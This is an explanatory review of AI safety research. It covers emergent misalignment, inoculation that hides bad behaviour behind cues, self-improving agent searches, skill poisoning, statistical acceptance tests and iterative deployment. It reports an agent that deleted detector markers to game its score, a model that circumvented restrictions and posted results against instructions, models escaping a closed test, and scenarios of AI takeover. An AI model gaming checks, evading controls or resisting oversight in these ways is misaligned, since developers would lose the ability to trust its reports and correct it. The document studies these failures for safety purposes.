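The method worked less well in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on three models. The researchers trained the models on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination (stating invented facts). Without steering, the models scored between 89% and 100% for the encouraged trait, and at the highest steering strength they still scored between 28% and 95%. One possible reason is that Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them.

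Steering against hallucination had a much larger effect on something nobody had aimed at, which was how often the models complied with harmful requests:

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Same, full steering | Hallucination score, full steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 22% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72% | 4% | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91% | 6% | 70% |

Much of that improvement may only undo damage from the hallucination data. After training on sycophancy data instead, the same Llama model complied with 8% of harmful requests. Steering against sycophancy then raised the figure to 12%, though results on a second safety test improved slightly. On the largest model, compliance in that second test rose from 42% to 59%. None of these changes showed up in scores for general knowledge or coherence. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes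 may be noise, but a developer who had tested only the target trait and general ability would have missed the large ones too.

### Toxic text in pretraining

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added abusive text much earlier, during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers usually filter abusive text out of this data. Li and colleagues suspected that filtering makes abusive output harder to remove later.

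Their argument is geometric. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They measure the entanglement of concept $i$ by its largest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j| ,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If a concept is rare in the training data, its direction tends to overlap heavily with others, and pushing the model away from it damages those as well. In a tiny artificial model, giving a rare concept more examples reduced its entanglement.

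They then trained a series of models with about a billion parameters each, all on the same amount of clean web text. To this they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data. After training, they steered the models away from toxic language at three strengths. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on one of their two tests.

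| Pretraining data | No steering | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41 | 36 | 28 | 20 |
| 10% from 4chan | 50 | 16 | 8 | 3 |

The model trained with 4chan data is worse than the clean model before steering but much better after it. Steering harms ordinary language ability, so the fairest comparison is between settings that do about equal harm. Medium steering of the 4chan model does about as much harm as strong steering of the clean one, but results in a toxicity of 8 rather than 20. The benefit peaked at around 10% 4chan data and shrank above that.

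How much the 4chan data helped depended on the later fix. Preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, reduced toxicity to 39 for the clean model and 27 for the model trained on 10% 4chan data. After ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, their scores were nearly the same, at 39 and 38. With strong steering, the 4chan model was also slightly more resistant to an automated attack that searches for prompts to make it misbehave. The attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts, compared with 46% for the clean model, a gap that could be due to chance.

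These are small models, with two training runs per mixture, and rude language is a fairly mild harm, so the results don't show that developers should add instructions for making weapons to pretraining data. The advantage also lasts only while the model is being steered. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without steering and get a toxicity of 50 instead of 41.

### Building a dangerous copy

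OpenAI had that problem with gpt-oss, since users would be free to undo any safety training. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI made the dangerous copy to answer two questions. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, or in hacking. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

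Wallace and colleagues gave the copy a web browser and trained it on biology questions, including some that asked it to find errors another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. The copy scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical know-how and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On a separate set from the non-profit SecureBio, it matched o3 approximately on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, the open model in that comparison.

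After training on 264 hacking challenges, the copy did only slightly better on professional-level challenges, and the gain was within the margin of error. Without hints, neither it nor o3 solved any of the exercises that required attacking a whole simulated network. The copy failed mostly for general reasons, such as losing track of time or giving up too soon. By one estimate, it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional-level challenges. An attacker might manage that many on a private copy of some software, but hardly on a live system without being noticed.

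OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model didn't reach High in either area even after this training. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The company considered both findings, among other factors, when it decided to publish the weights.

This is close to an ideal exploratory step, because the copy informed an irreversible decision and was itself easy to contain. But it shows only what OpenAI managed to get out of the model. An attacker with better data or later methods might get more, and can keep trying for as long as the weights exist. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also didn't fine-tune rival open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated how much gpt-oss added. They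 warn against looking only at the added risk of each release, because individually small increases could eventually add up to a dangerous level.

### Bad training that spreads

OpenAI could put its copy aside without checking what else the training had changed. A developer who intends to keep the model needs to check, because bad training in one area can affect behaviour in others. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original results and then tests several repairs.

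In the original experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task. Tan and colleagues also produced some emergent misalignment with harmless training data, by training a model to express odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos.

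Anthropic found a more realistic case in November 2025, which Dubiński and colleagues also describe. Models that learned to cheat in the company's production training environments became more broadly misaligned. Anthropic then gave them its usual safety training, which was based on human preferences in chat-like conversations. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

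Inoculation worked better than this later repair. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%. Even a small change in procedure weakened the result, as happened when researchers rewrote the instructions afterwards and fine-tuned a model on the edited records. The evidence for inoculation in production also comes from one company's training process.

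### Repairs that hide the problem

Dubiński and colleagues suspected that some apparent fixes had only made the misalignment depend on particular cues. They asked models that looked repaired the usual questions again, but added something to the prompt that resembled the bad training data.

| Model and repair | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code mixed with four times as much harmless chat | under 0.4% | 22% |
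| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching purposes | near 0% | 7% |

In the first two rows, the cue was a request to format the answer as Python code. The questions still had nothing to do with code, and with the cue the models gave the same broad range of bad answers as before. The second row is much more encouraging than the first, because harmless training after the insecure code nearly removed the effect, while harmless training mixed in with it mostly hid it. The two experiments used different amounts of data, though, so they don't prove that the order of training made the difference.

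Inoculated models gave the most extreme result. One dataset teaches GPT-4.1 to adopt the identity of Adolf Hitler through answers such as naming Wagner as its favourite composer. Without inoculation, the trained model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten passed when tested without the instruction, and most of those called themselves Hitler 1% of the time or less. When the researchers added the instruction back, the same nine called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time.

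These ten runs are the closest the experiments come to measuring the chance that a detour works. That chance is about 90% if judged by ordinary questions, well above the 58% that the rebuild in the first section needed, but close to zero if judged by behaviour under the original instruction. Which figure a developer should use depends on how likely users are to give that instruction.

A prompt may bring the persona back by accident. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so up to 90% of the time in some models and never in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought it back at a substantial rate. But with a different inoculating instruction, only prompts very similar to it had this effect, so the outcome is hard to predict from one experiment.

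Some training choices make inoculation work better. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to tell obvious lies in answer to trivia questions, with an instruction telling it to do so. When they gave the model that instruction again, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. With DeepSeek V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. However, most of that drop also occurred when the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the markers around it, so the format may matter as much as the content. Both choices make the experiment more like Anthropic's production training, which may partly explain why inoculation seemed to work better there.

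Other researchers have found both weak and strong versions of the effect. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the obvious-lies experiment on Qwen3-32B and got only 3 misaligned answers out of 721 with a harmless cue, which agrees with the low rate Dubiński and colleagues found for the same model and data. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation to a stage before fine-tuning and built the instructions around an invented token. All three cues it tested increased misalignment. Negating the instruction often still brought out bad behaviour, though the strength of this effect varied widely between runs.

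In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Rolf (2026) examined seven set-ups and argue that part of inoculation's apparent benefit comes from the model learning to misbehave only when it sees the instruction. When they varied the instruction's wording during training, the model's behaviour depended less on the instruction, and both good and bad traits carried over more to ordinary use.

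Grant and colleagues offer evidence that the instruction does more than label the bad behaviour. If it were only a label, any sentence should work, yet random sentences and instructions about other traits gave no protection in their tests. Inoculation probably works partly as a label and partly in some other way. Dubiński and colleagues point out that these repairs often reduce misalignment even when the cue is present, so they may still be worth using.

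Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that brings out the most bad behaviour before fine-tuning. But a small 2026 study by Joseph Bejjani, which Dubiński and colleagues cite, found a nearly perfect correlation between how well an instruction protected the model and how strongly it triggered the bad behaviour when someone used it again. A developer who follows the recommendation may therefore get a model that does best in tests but misbehaves most when given that instruction.

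### Telling a repair from a disguise

Someone who made a model worse on purpose has an advantage over someone who did it by accident because they know what they trained it on. They can test the model by putting the inoculating instruction back, or by using paraphrases of it, its opposite, and unrelated sentences that share a few of its words. They can also format harmless questions like the bad training examples. When the bad data is accidental, Dubiński and colleagues think a developer is unlikely to guess the right cue, and searching all possible cues may not be practical. Findings from October and November 2026 make this harder still, because they suggest that subtly harmful data can look safe and can stay harmful even after clean data is added.

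The chance of detecting misalignment also depends on the number of test answers. The GPT-4o model trained on 10,000 harmless chats after its insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the cue and about a tenth as often without it. The standard test uses eight questions with 100 answers each. If the answers are independent, a developer who runs it once has about a 28% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer without the cue and a 96% chance with it. Without the cue, the developer would need about ten times as many answers to have the same chance as with it.

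The tests should also cover the kind of work the model will do, since Anthropic's repaired models looked fine in chat but not always when they worked as agents. Even a company with a large testing programme can miss serious problems. In a 2026 review of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe.

A model's activations can help developers decide which prompts to test. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the activations under a new prompt with those under the inoculating instruction. The more similar they were, the more strongly the prompt revived the suppressed behaviour, and this similarity predicted the revival better than similarity in wording did. A developer could use the measure to rank thousands of ordinary prompts and test the riskiest first, but only if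 they know the inoculating instruction.

Researchers can also use activations to check whether training has changed the model itself. Grant and colleagues measured how far the activations of several finished models pointed in the evil direction, with no vector or instruction present. The measurement was lower for the model trained with preventative steering than for the original model, and slightly higher for the inoculated model. This is some evidence that steering really removed the trait, at least along the one direction they measured.

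A developer who finds a cue can train against it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes one way, in which the developer records the inoculated model's answers without the instruction, then trains it to give the same answers with the instruction. Good behavior on that cue afterwards proves little about other cues, so the developer needs to keep some cues out of training and use them only for testing.

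A tougher check of a repair is to try to bring the behaviour back by fine-tuning. OpenAI fine-tuned a copy of gpt-oss to remove its refusals. The released model scored zero on one test about making biological threats because it refused to answer. After retraining, the copy outscored human experts on the same test. Some of the gain came from new biology training, but much of it came from ability that the refusals had hidden. A repair that only an attacker with the weights could undo may be good enough if the weights will stay private, but not if they are published.

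None of these checks can show that later training has restored the earlier model. Further training produces a third model, which may behave like the first on every question tested but differ on others. The reliable way to recover the original model is to save a copy of its weights before fine-tuning and load that copy afterward. This requires little more than storage, but the developer loses whatever the model has learned since the copy was made.

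## Experiments on automated search over agents and architectures

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers chose each detour and took one at a time. Search programs take many steps without human approval, and some are designed to keep worse candidates because better ones may descend from them.

Early neural architecture search worried few people. A program proposed designs for a neural network, trained each one, scored it on a fixed set of data, and used the scores to propose more. The candidates were typically models such as image classifiers. A bad one mislabelled photographs and wasted computing time, but it couldn't delete a file, send a message or alter the program that scored it. Researchers could therefore keep as many poor candidates as they liked.

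This changed when the candidates became agents, which run code and can rewrite their own. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the idea of self-rewriting programs to the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. That program would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would increase its expected utility. Nobody can prove this about a complicated AI system, so later designs test each change instead. In some of the newest designs, the agent can also edit the procedure that produces the changes.

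### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known system of this kind. Each agent is a language model wrapped in Python code that gives it instructions and tools and controls how it approaches a task. The search changes this code but not the model's weights. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole.

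The system keeps an archive, a store of past agents that starts with this one, and repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to be chosen, and so are those with few working children.
2. Have a separate model read the records of a task the parent failed and suggest one general improvement.
3. Let the parent make that improvement to a copy of its own code. The result is the child.
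4. Test the child on ten programming tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents face another 140.
5. Add the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise discard it.

The weight that an agent gets in the first step is

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(a-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $a$ is the share of tasks it solved and $n$ is its number of working children. With no children, an agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of an agent that solves a fifth. After nine working children its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. Every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance.

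Only 51% of the children in the main experiment could still edit code. The archive therefore held agents that were worse than their parents but none that had lost this basic ability.

### Whether the worse intermediates helped

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements carried over when Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with a newer one, with which the best agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks and the first agent 19%.

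They also ran three altered versions of the search. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a subset of 50 tasks.

| Search | Agent that it modifies next | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any in the archive, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | The best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed improver | Any in the archive, but the first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
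| No archive | The latest that can still edit code | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive, shown in the last row, accepts every change that leaves the agent able to edit code, however bad its score, so its result does not come from refusing worse steps. It cannot return to an earlier agent, so one poor change makes the next improvement harder. On Polyglot, the search ended where it had started. Accepting worse steps helped here only when the search also kept the earlier agents.

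Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that rejected every drop in score would have ended this lineage at round 4. This is the most direct evidence that an automated search over AI agents can reach a better system through a worse one, as in valley crossing in optimisation theory.

The evidence is limited because the greedy version differs from the full system in more than its treatment of dips. It also ignores agents that improved on their parents without becoming the best overall. A cleaner test would keep the archive but delete every child that scored below its parent, and none of the four versions does this. The dips may also be partly noise. If an agent solves 40% of 60 tasks, its score has a standard error of about six percentage points, so a small drop could be chance.

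The full system averaged 40.7% over three runs on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The greedy version's 30% is well outside the usual range, which gives some reassurance that the difference is not due to chance. For SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues report a single run of the full system, which took two weeks and cost about $22,000. The runs without an archive or with a fixed improver cost about $10,000 each, so the full system also had more than twice the budget.

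A later comparison is less favourable to archives. In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) compared an archive search with a linear search that always revised the latest agent. Each search made ten revisions, guided by ten development tasks, and submitted the candidate that scored best on those tasks. Across two model families and two sets of tasks, the archive search won once, by 86.4% to 81.8%, and lost three times, by one to three points. Ten revisions may be too few for an archive to matter, and the linear search could still submit an earlier candidate if it had scored best.

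Yang and colleagues' own method uses no task scores during the search. Each agent revises itself after reading records of earlier revisions, and the revised version replaces it even if it is worse. After ten generations, the two final agents' average score beat the original agent's in all six settings. Unlike the 2025 search without an archive, this one improved even though it always built on the latest agent, perhaps because newer models make fewer damaging changes.

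An agent's own score may also be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by how productive a whole family of agents is. In the first system, many later agents built on agent 24, whose new editing tool could replace a chosen piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file.

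The main limitation for decisions about interim risk is that all these dips are in programming scores. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with time limits and little network access, and never used the agents for real work. A worse intermediate agent cost them some money. Their experiment supports keeping weak candidates under those conditions, but it can't show whether a period of lower safety leads to a safer system.

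### How one agent gamed the measure

Zhang and colleagues applied the search to a safety-related problem and found an agent that gamed its score. With very long inputs, the model sometimes pretended to use a tool, writing that it had run tests and that all of them had passed when it had run none. The researchers wanted the search to find agents that did this less often.

To detect pretence, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool's output. Agents could score up to 2 for avoiding pretence and using real tools.

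After several changes, one line of agents reached a score of 1.67 without cheating. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes, but it did so by removing the markers the detector relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still pretend as before, but the detector could no longer catch it.

The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and they report that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding it wasn't enough in this case because the detector depended on markers written by code that the agent could edit. The researchers noticed the trick when they inspected the change. In the main programming experiment, they inspected the agents and found no sign of memorised answers.

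### What happens to safety as agents improve themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety directly in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways, and they studied four pathways: an agent may retrain its model, accumulate memories, build or import tools, or rearrange its workflow.

The memory and workflow experiments tested agents on a standard set of 160 requests for malicious code before and after self-improvement. To improve itself, the memory agent summarised strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. The workflow agent spent 20 rounds looking for the best way to organise its work on programming problems.

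| Agent | Requests refused | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, before | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Memory, after | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| Memory, after, with a caution added | 66.9% | 13.1% |
| Workflow, before | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| Workflow, after | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| Workflow, after, with a caution added | 13.1% | 77.5% |

The memory agent's caution was to treat its memories as references, not rules, and the workflow agent's was to consider safety when combining answers. Both cautions recovered only a small part of what the agents had lost.

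The improved workflow wrote three solutions and tended to pick the most detailed one. Detailed malware is more dangerous than a sketch, so the workflow could add risk even though it looked harmless. The memory result is harder to interpret, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the strategies from the effect of having a lot of programming advice in the prompt.

On the model pathway, every model that trained on tasks it generated became less safe, even though the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. In one family, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. One of these models gave safe answers 59.5% of the time after self-training. Extra safety training raised this to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. A separate agent that learned to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

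The tool experiments used 25 pairs of tasks, in which an agent could build a tool during a harmless task and then use it in one where security mattered. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average. There are no figures from before self-improvement, so we can't tell whether the agents would have done any better by writing fresh code. When Shao and colleagues offered agents 371 software projects containing hidden malicious code, the most careful model refused 7.3% of them. An instruction to check for danger raised that to 69%.

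In each case the search was optimising something other than safety, and safety fell as a side effect. A developer who watched only the programming score would have seen steady progress. Nothing in the results suggests that safety would have recovered if the search had run longer, so these declines don't look like a temporary step towards a better result.

The decline can also be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent with a memory behaved consistently until round 60, then became much less safe. Some rounds earlier, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned from this to hand out refunds. Occasional safety checks could easily miss such a change for some time.

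### Unsafe skills that agents save and reuse

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced harmful behaviour from the task in which an agent learned it to a later, innocent task. Many agents save useful procedures as "skills". In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to write a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard set-up. Much later, somebody requests the standard set-up for a new project, and the agent leaks that project's settings too.

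The researchers built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternated groups of three malicious tasks with groups of three related harmless ones, and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers erased everything between tasks except the skill library, so that any later harm had to come through the library. They tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods.

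All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 loaded them in the new session, and 15 then caused harm. In the two combinations the researchers examined more closely, exposure to three malicious tasks raised the rate of harm in the new session from 16% to 35%, and another six raised it only to 41%. Learning skills also made agents better at harmless tasks in 15 combinations, so a developer who chose a method by usefulness alone might well choose a dangerous one.

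Nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were malicious, so this experiment tests deliberate attacks. When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

Mao and colleagues also built a defence, SafeEvolve. One model checks each new skill for unsafe steps, and another deletes or narrows them. When the agent later looks for a skill, the system favours useful, low-risk ones, and it retires any that keep leading to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, is designed to preserve more of the useful steps. The table compares both versions with other defences on one agent, averaged over two methods of learning skills.

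| Defence | Harm in the new session | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, but judging usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, which applies fixed security rules | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve cut harm by four-fifths, but the agent completed fewer tasks. With SecureClaw, an existing tool, the agent caused harm in only one more of 150 task runs and did much better on useful work. The agent loaded an unsafe skill in 8.7% of the final tasks under SafeEvolve, compared with 24.7% under SecureClaw, a difference that could matter over a longer period. Neither tool did much to stop direct requests for harm during the learning phase, which succeeded about two-thirds of the time under both.

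### Why a safety rule inside editable code is exposed

An agent that can edit all its own code can also edit any safety rule written there. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that such a rule becomes one more thing for the search to optimise. Suppose an agent's code requires permission before deleting files, and this sometimes makes the agent run out of time on a test. A child agent without the check will score slightly higher, so the search is likely to select it, even if nobody asked for weaker security and no agent intended harm.

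The agent that removed its markers shows that this can happen, and that moving the judge outside the editable code isn't enough if the judge relies on evidence the agent produces. In SelfSearch, a fixed program outside the agent's code runs the model and its tools, records what happens, and enforces the spending limits, so an agent that rewrote its own logging would still leave a complete record.

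*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) has a wider protected layer, which contains the test, access to the test data, the rule for accepting changes, and the running total of how much error the search has already risked. Approval under the old rule isn't valid for a change to any of these.

A rule can be bad even if it is protected. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, point out that a judge that rewards finished tasks and overlooks broken permissions will keep selecting unsafe changes. They recommend making the security check part of the selection step, so that a child that bypasses permissions can't be accepted, however well it scores.

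Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the process for choosing parents outside their agents' reach, mainly to save computation, and note that this may slow improvement. They suggest that a future system might edit both, but they also suggest giving it a part that it can't modify and that can halt the rest.

### Three rules for accepting a change

The most permissive rule is to keep every candidate that works, but in isolation, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. This rule suits a search in which a bad candidate can only waste money. It doesn't show that the winner is good, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. If 80 agents each had a true success rate of 40% and each attempted 60 tasks, the highest score would be about 55%.

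A stricter rule is to test each change before building on it. The simplest test accepts any change that raises the agent's score. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, found that on average 45.6% of the changes accepted this way hadn't really improved the agent. Part of this is due to chance differences in scores, and the rest comes from reusing the same test tasks until the search has adapted to them.

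A proper statistical test lowers that figure, but its errors accumulate over repeated tests. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing a change it should reject. If a search proposes $k$ such changes and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^k$, which exceeds 50% after 14 changes.

If a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe changes, the share of accepted changes that are unsafe can be much higher than 5%. Suppose only ten of 200 proposals are safe and the test passes eight of them. It will also pass about 5% of the other 190, which is nine or ten, so more than half the accepted changes would be unsafe.

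Wu and colleagues therefore fix a total error budget $\delta$ for the whole search. Test number $k$ may use only part of it, for example

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} .$$

However many tests the search runs, their separate chances of a wrong acceptance add up to at most $\delta$, so the chance of even one wrong acceptance is also at most $\delta$. The tests don't have to be independent, but each must be valid given everything the search has already done.

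The next table applies this to a safety test with a total budget of 5%. The test should reject any change that causes harm in at least 1% of runs, and it passes a change only if no test run causes harm.

| Bad changes tested so far | Chance that at least one passes at 5% per test | Error allowed for the latest test under the budget | Harmless runs needed for the latest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 368 |
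| 10 | 40% | 0.045% | 766 |
| 40 | 87% | 0.003% | 1,035 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.0005% | 1,216 |

Without the budget, each test would need 299 harmless runs. The budget raises that to 1,216 for the hundredth test, about four times as many, which many developers could afford. The bigger problem is that the longer test rejects more good changes. A change that causes harm in only 0.1% of runs has a 74% chance of getting through 299 runs without causing any, but only a 30% chance of getting through 1,216. A test that allowed a few harmful runs would reject fewer good changes, but it would need even more runs.

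In practice the difference between the two rules can be small. Wu and colleagues simulated 40-round searches that tested whether each change was an improvement. With a 5% error allowed per test, 3.4% to 4.0% of searches accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. This is far below the 87% in the table, because many proposals were good, an initial screen removed others, and the test was stricter than it had to be. A total error budget lowered the figure to 0.2% or less. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and the searches ended with lower scores because they also rejected more of the useful changes.

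In a second experiment, where the searches adjusted a numerical method, both rules clearly outperformed quick screening. With screening alone, 76.5% of searches accepted a harmful change at one setting. With either kind of statistical test, none of 2,000 did, but the tests took eight or nine times as many comparisons. The case for a total budget therefore rests more on its guarantee than on these results. Separate 5% tests offer no such guarantee to a developer who can't predict how many bad changes a search will propose.

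A strict budget may also halt the search. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from each test has a fixed limit, the search will accept only a finite number of changes, however long it runs. Restarting with a new budget would cancel the original guarantee.

Gao and colleagues limit the share of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad, rather than the chance of accepting any such change. Each acceptance makes the next test easier to pass, so after nine acceptances, the same portion of the error budget allows a test ten times as lenient as at the start. Across three sets of tasks and two models, the share of accepted changes that brought no improvement fell to 2.8%, and the final agents scored higher than those produced under stricter statistical rules.

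Limiting the expected share of accepted changes that are bad is sensible for programming scores, where later progress can make up for a small loss, but it is a poor rule for irreversible harm. With a limit of 5%, a search that accepts 1,000 changes could include up to 50 bad ones on average. Wu and colleagues' budget limits the chance of a single wrong acceptance, but it counts a slightly worse change the same as a catastrophic one. They state that it doesn't limit catastrophic losses.

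If the Darwin Gödel Machine had required proof of improvement at every step, it would have rejected both of the dips in performance that led to its best agent. Developers can avoid this conflict by letting the search keep weak candidates in isolation and requiring a strict test before any candidate leaves. A search that produces 80 agents and submits one for real use can use its whole 5% allowance on that agent, so the agent would need 299 harmless runs in the example above.

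The strict test has to use tasks that were not used in the search, and it has to measure safety as well as skill. It should also check for bad behavior that appears only in response to particular cues, since the agent may have inherited some from its ancestors. The isolation has to hold for all 80 agents, because any that breaks out, as OpenAI's models did from a closed test in July 2026, will do so before it has taken the strict test.

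## What the record of staged releases shows

Tests before release can only catch the failures that somebody thought to look for. Developers who release a system in stages rely on early users to reveal some of the other failures while few people are exposed to them.

### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at any mental task, to arrive in a single jump. It thought the only way to prepare was to practise, so it treated early models such as GPT-2 with more caution than their abilities seemed to need. OpenAI now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. It argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because people learn how to make the next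 system safe by using the current one.

The argument assumes that theory and laboratory tests miss some failures. It also assumes that abilities grow gradually, so that a failure found in today's model does less damage than the same failure would do in a later one. Finally, it assumes that lessons from one model apply to later ones, though OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. OpenAI also says that some future models may carry unacceptable risks, in which case it might offer them only to trusted users, or release tools the models have developed but not the models themselves.

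OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that supports the argument well. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods kept looking for ways round restrictions that had stopped earlier models. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews a whole series of actions instead of one at a time. When it reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, the company had seen no serious circumvention.

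The case shows that use can reveal what tests miss, but the use was internal, as with Mythos Preview, so it is weak evidence for public release. The rerun could cover only failures that somebody had noticed. The pause also did not undo everything, because the model had posted one result publicly against its instructions, and other people were already building on it by the time OpenAI took the post down.

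### When iteration fails

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, agrees that trying things and fixing what goes wrong would probably work for AI too, as long as people can see the problems. So if AI does kill everyone, the most likely reason is that this process failed. It might fail because abilities jump suddenly and the first system after the jump has to be right, because a system behaves well to deceive the people watching it, or because training against visible faults teaches it to hide them.

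Wentworth's argument is about where researchers should put their effort. It doesn't imply that staged release does harm, but it does make the record harder to interpret. Even if the most dangerous faults stay hidden, developers still find and repair the others. A long list of successful repairs is therefore likely whether or not iteration works, and shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether it does.

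The two situations can overlap, because some faults are only partly hidden. Researchers can also find ways to practise on hidden problems, as they did when they trained models on bad data and then searched for cues that brought the bad behaviour back.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that some failures are final. As *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* summarises it, people must get alignment (making an AI system pursue what they intend) right on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence. If they fail, everyone dies, so nobody can try again. What they learned beforehand under safe conditions has to hold in dangerous ones.

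What would count as such a try? Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties it to the first moment when AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. This could take four forms:

- One system could take over by itself.
- Several could take over by coordinating, and are able to coordinate.
- Several would succeed if they all happened to try within a short time, without coordinating.
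- Many systems, each seeking power over a longer period, would together leave humans without it.

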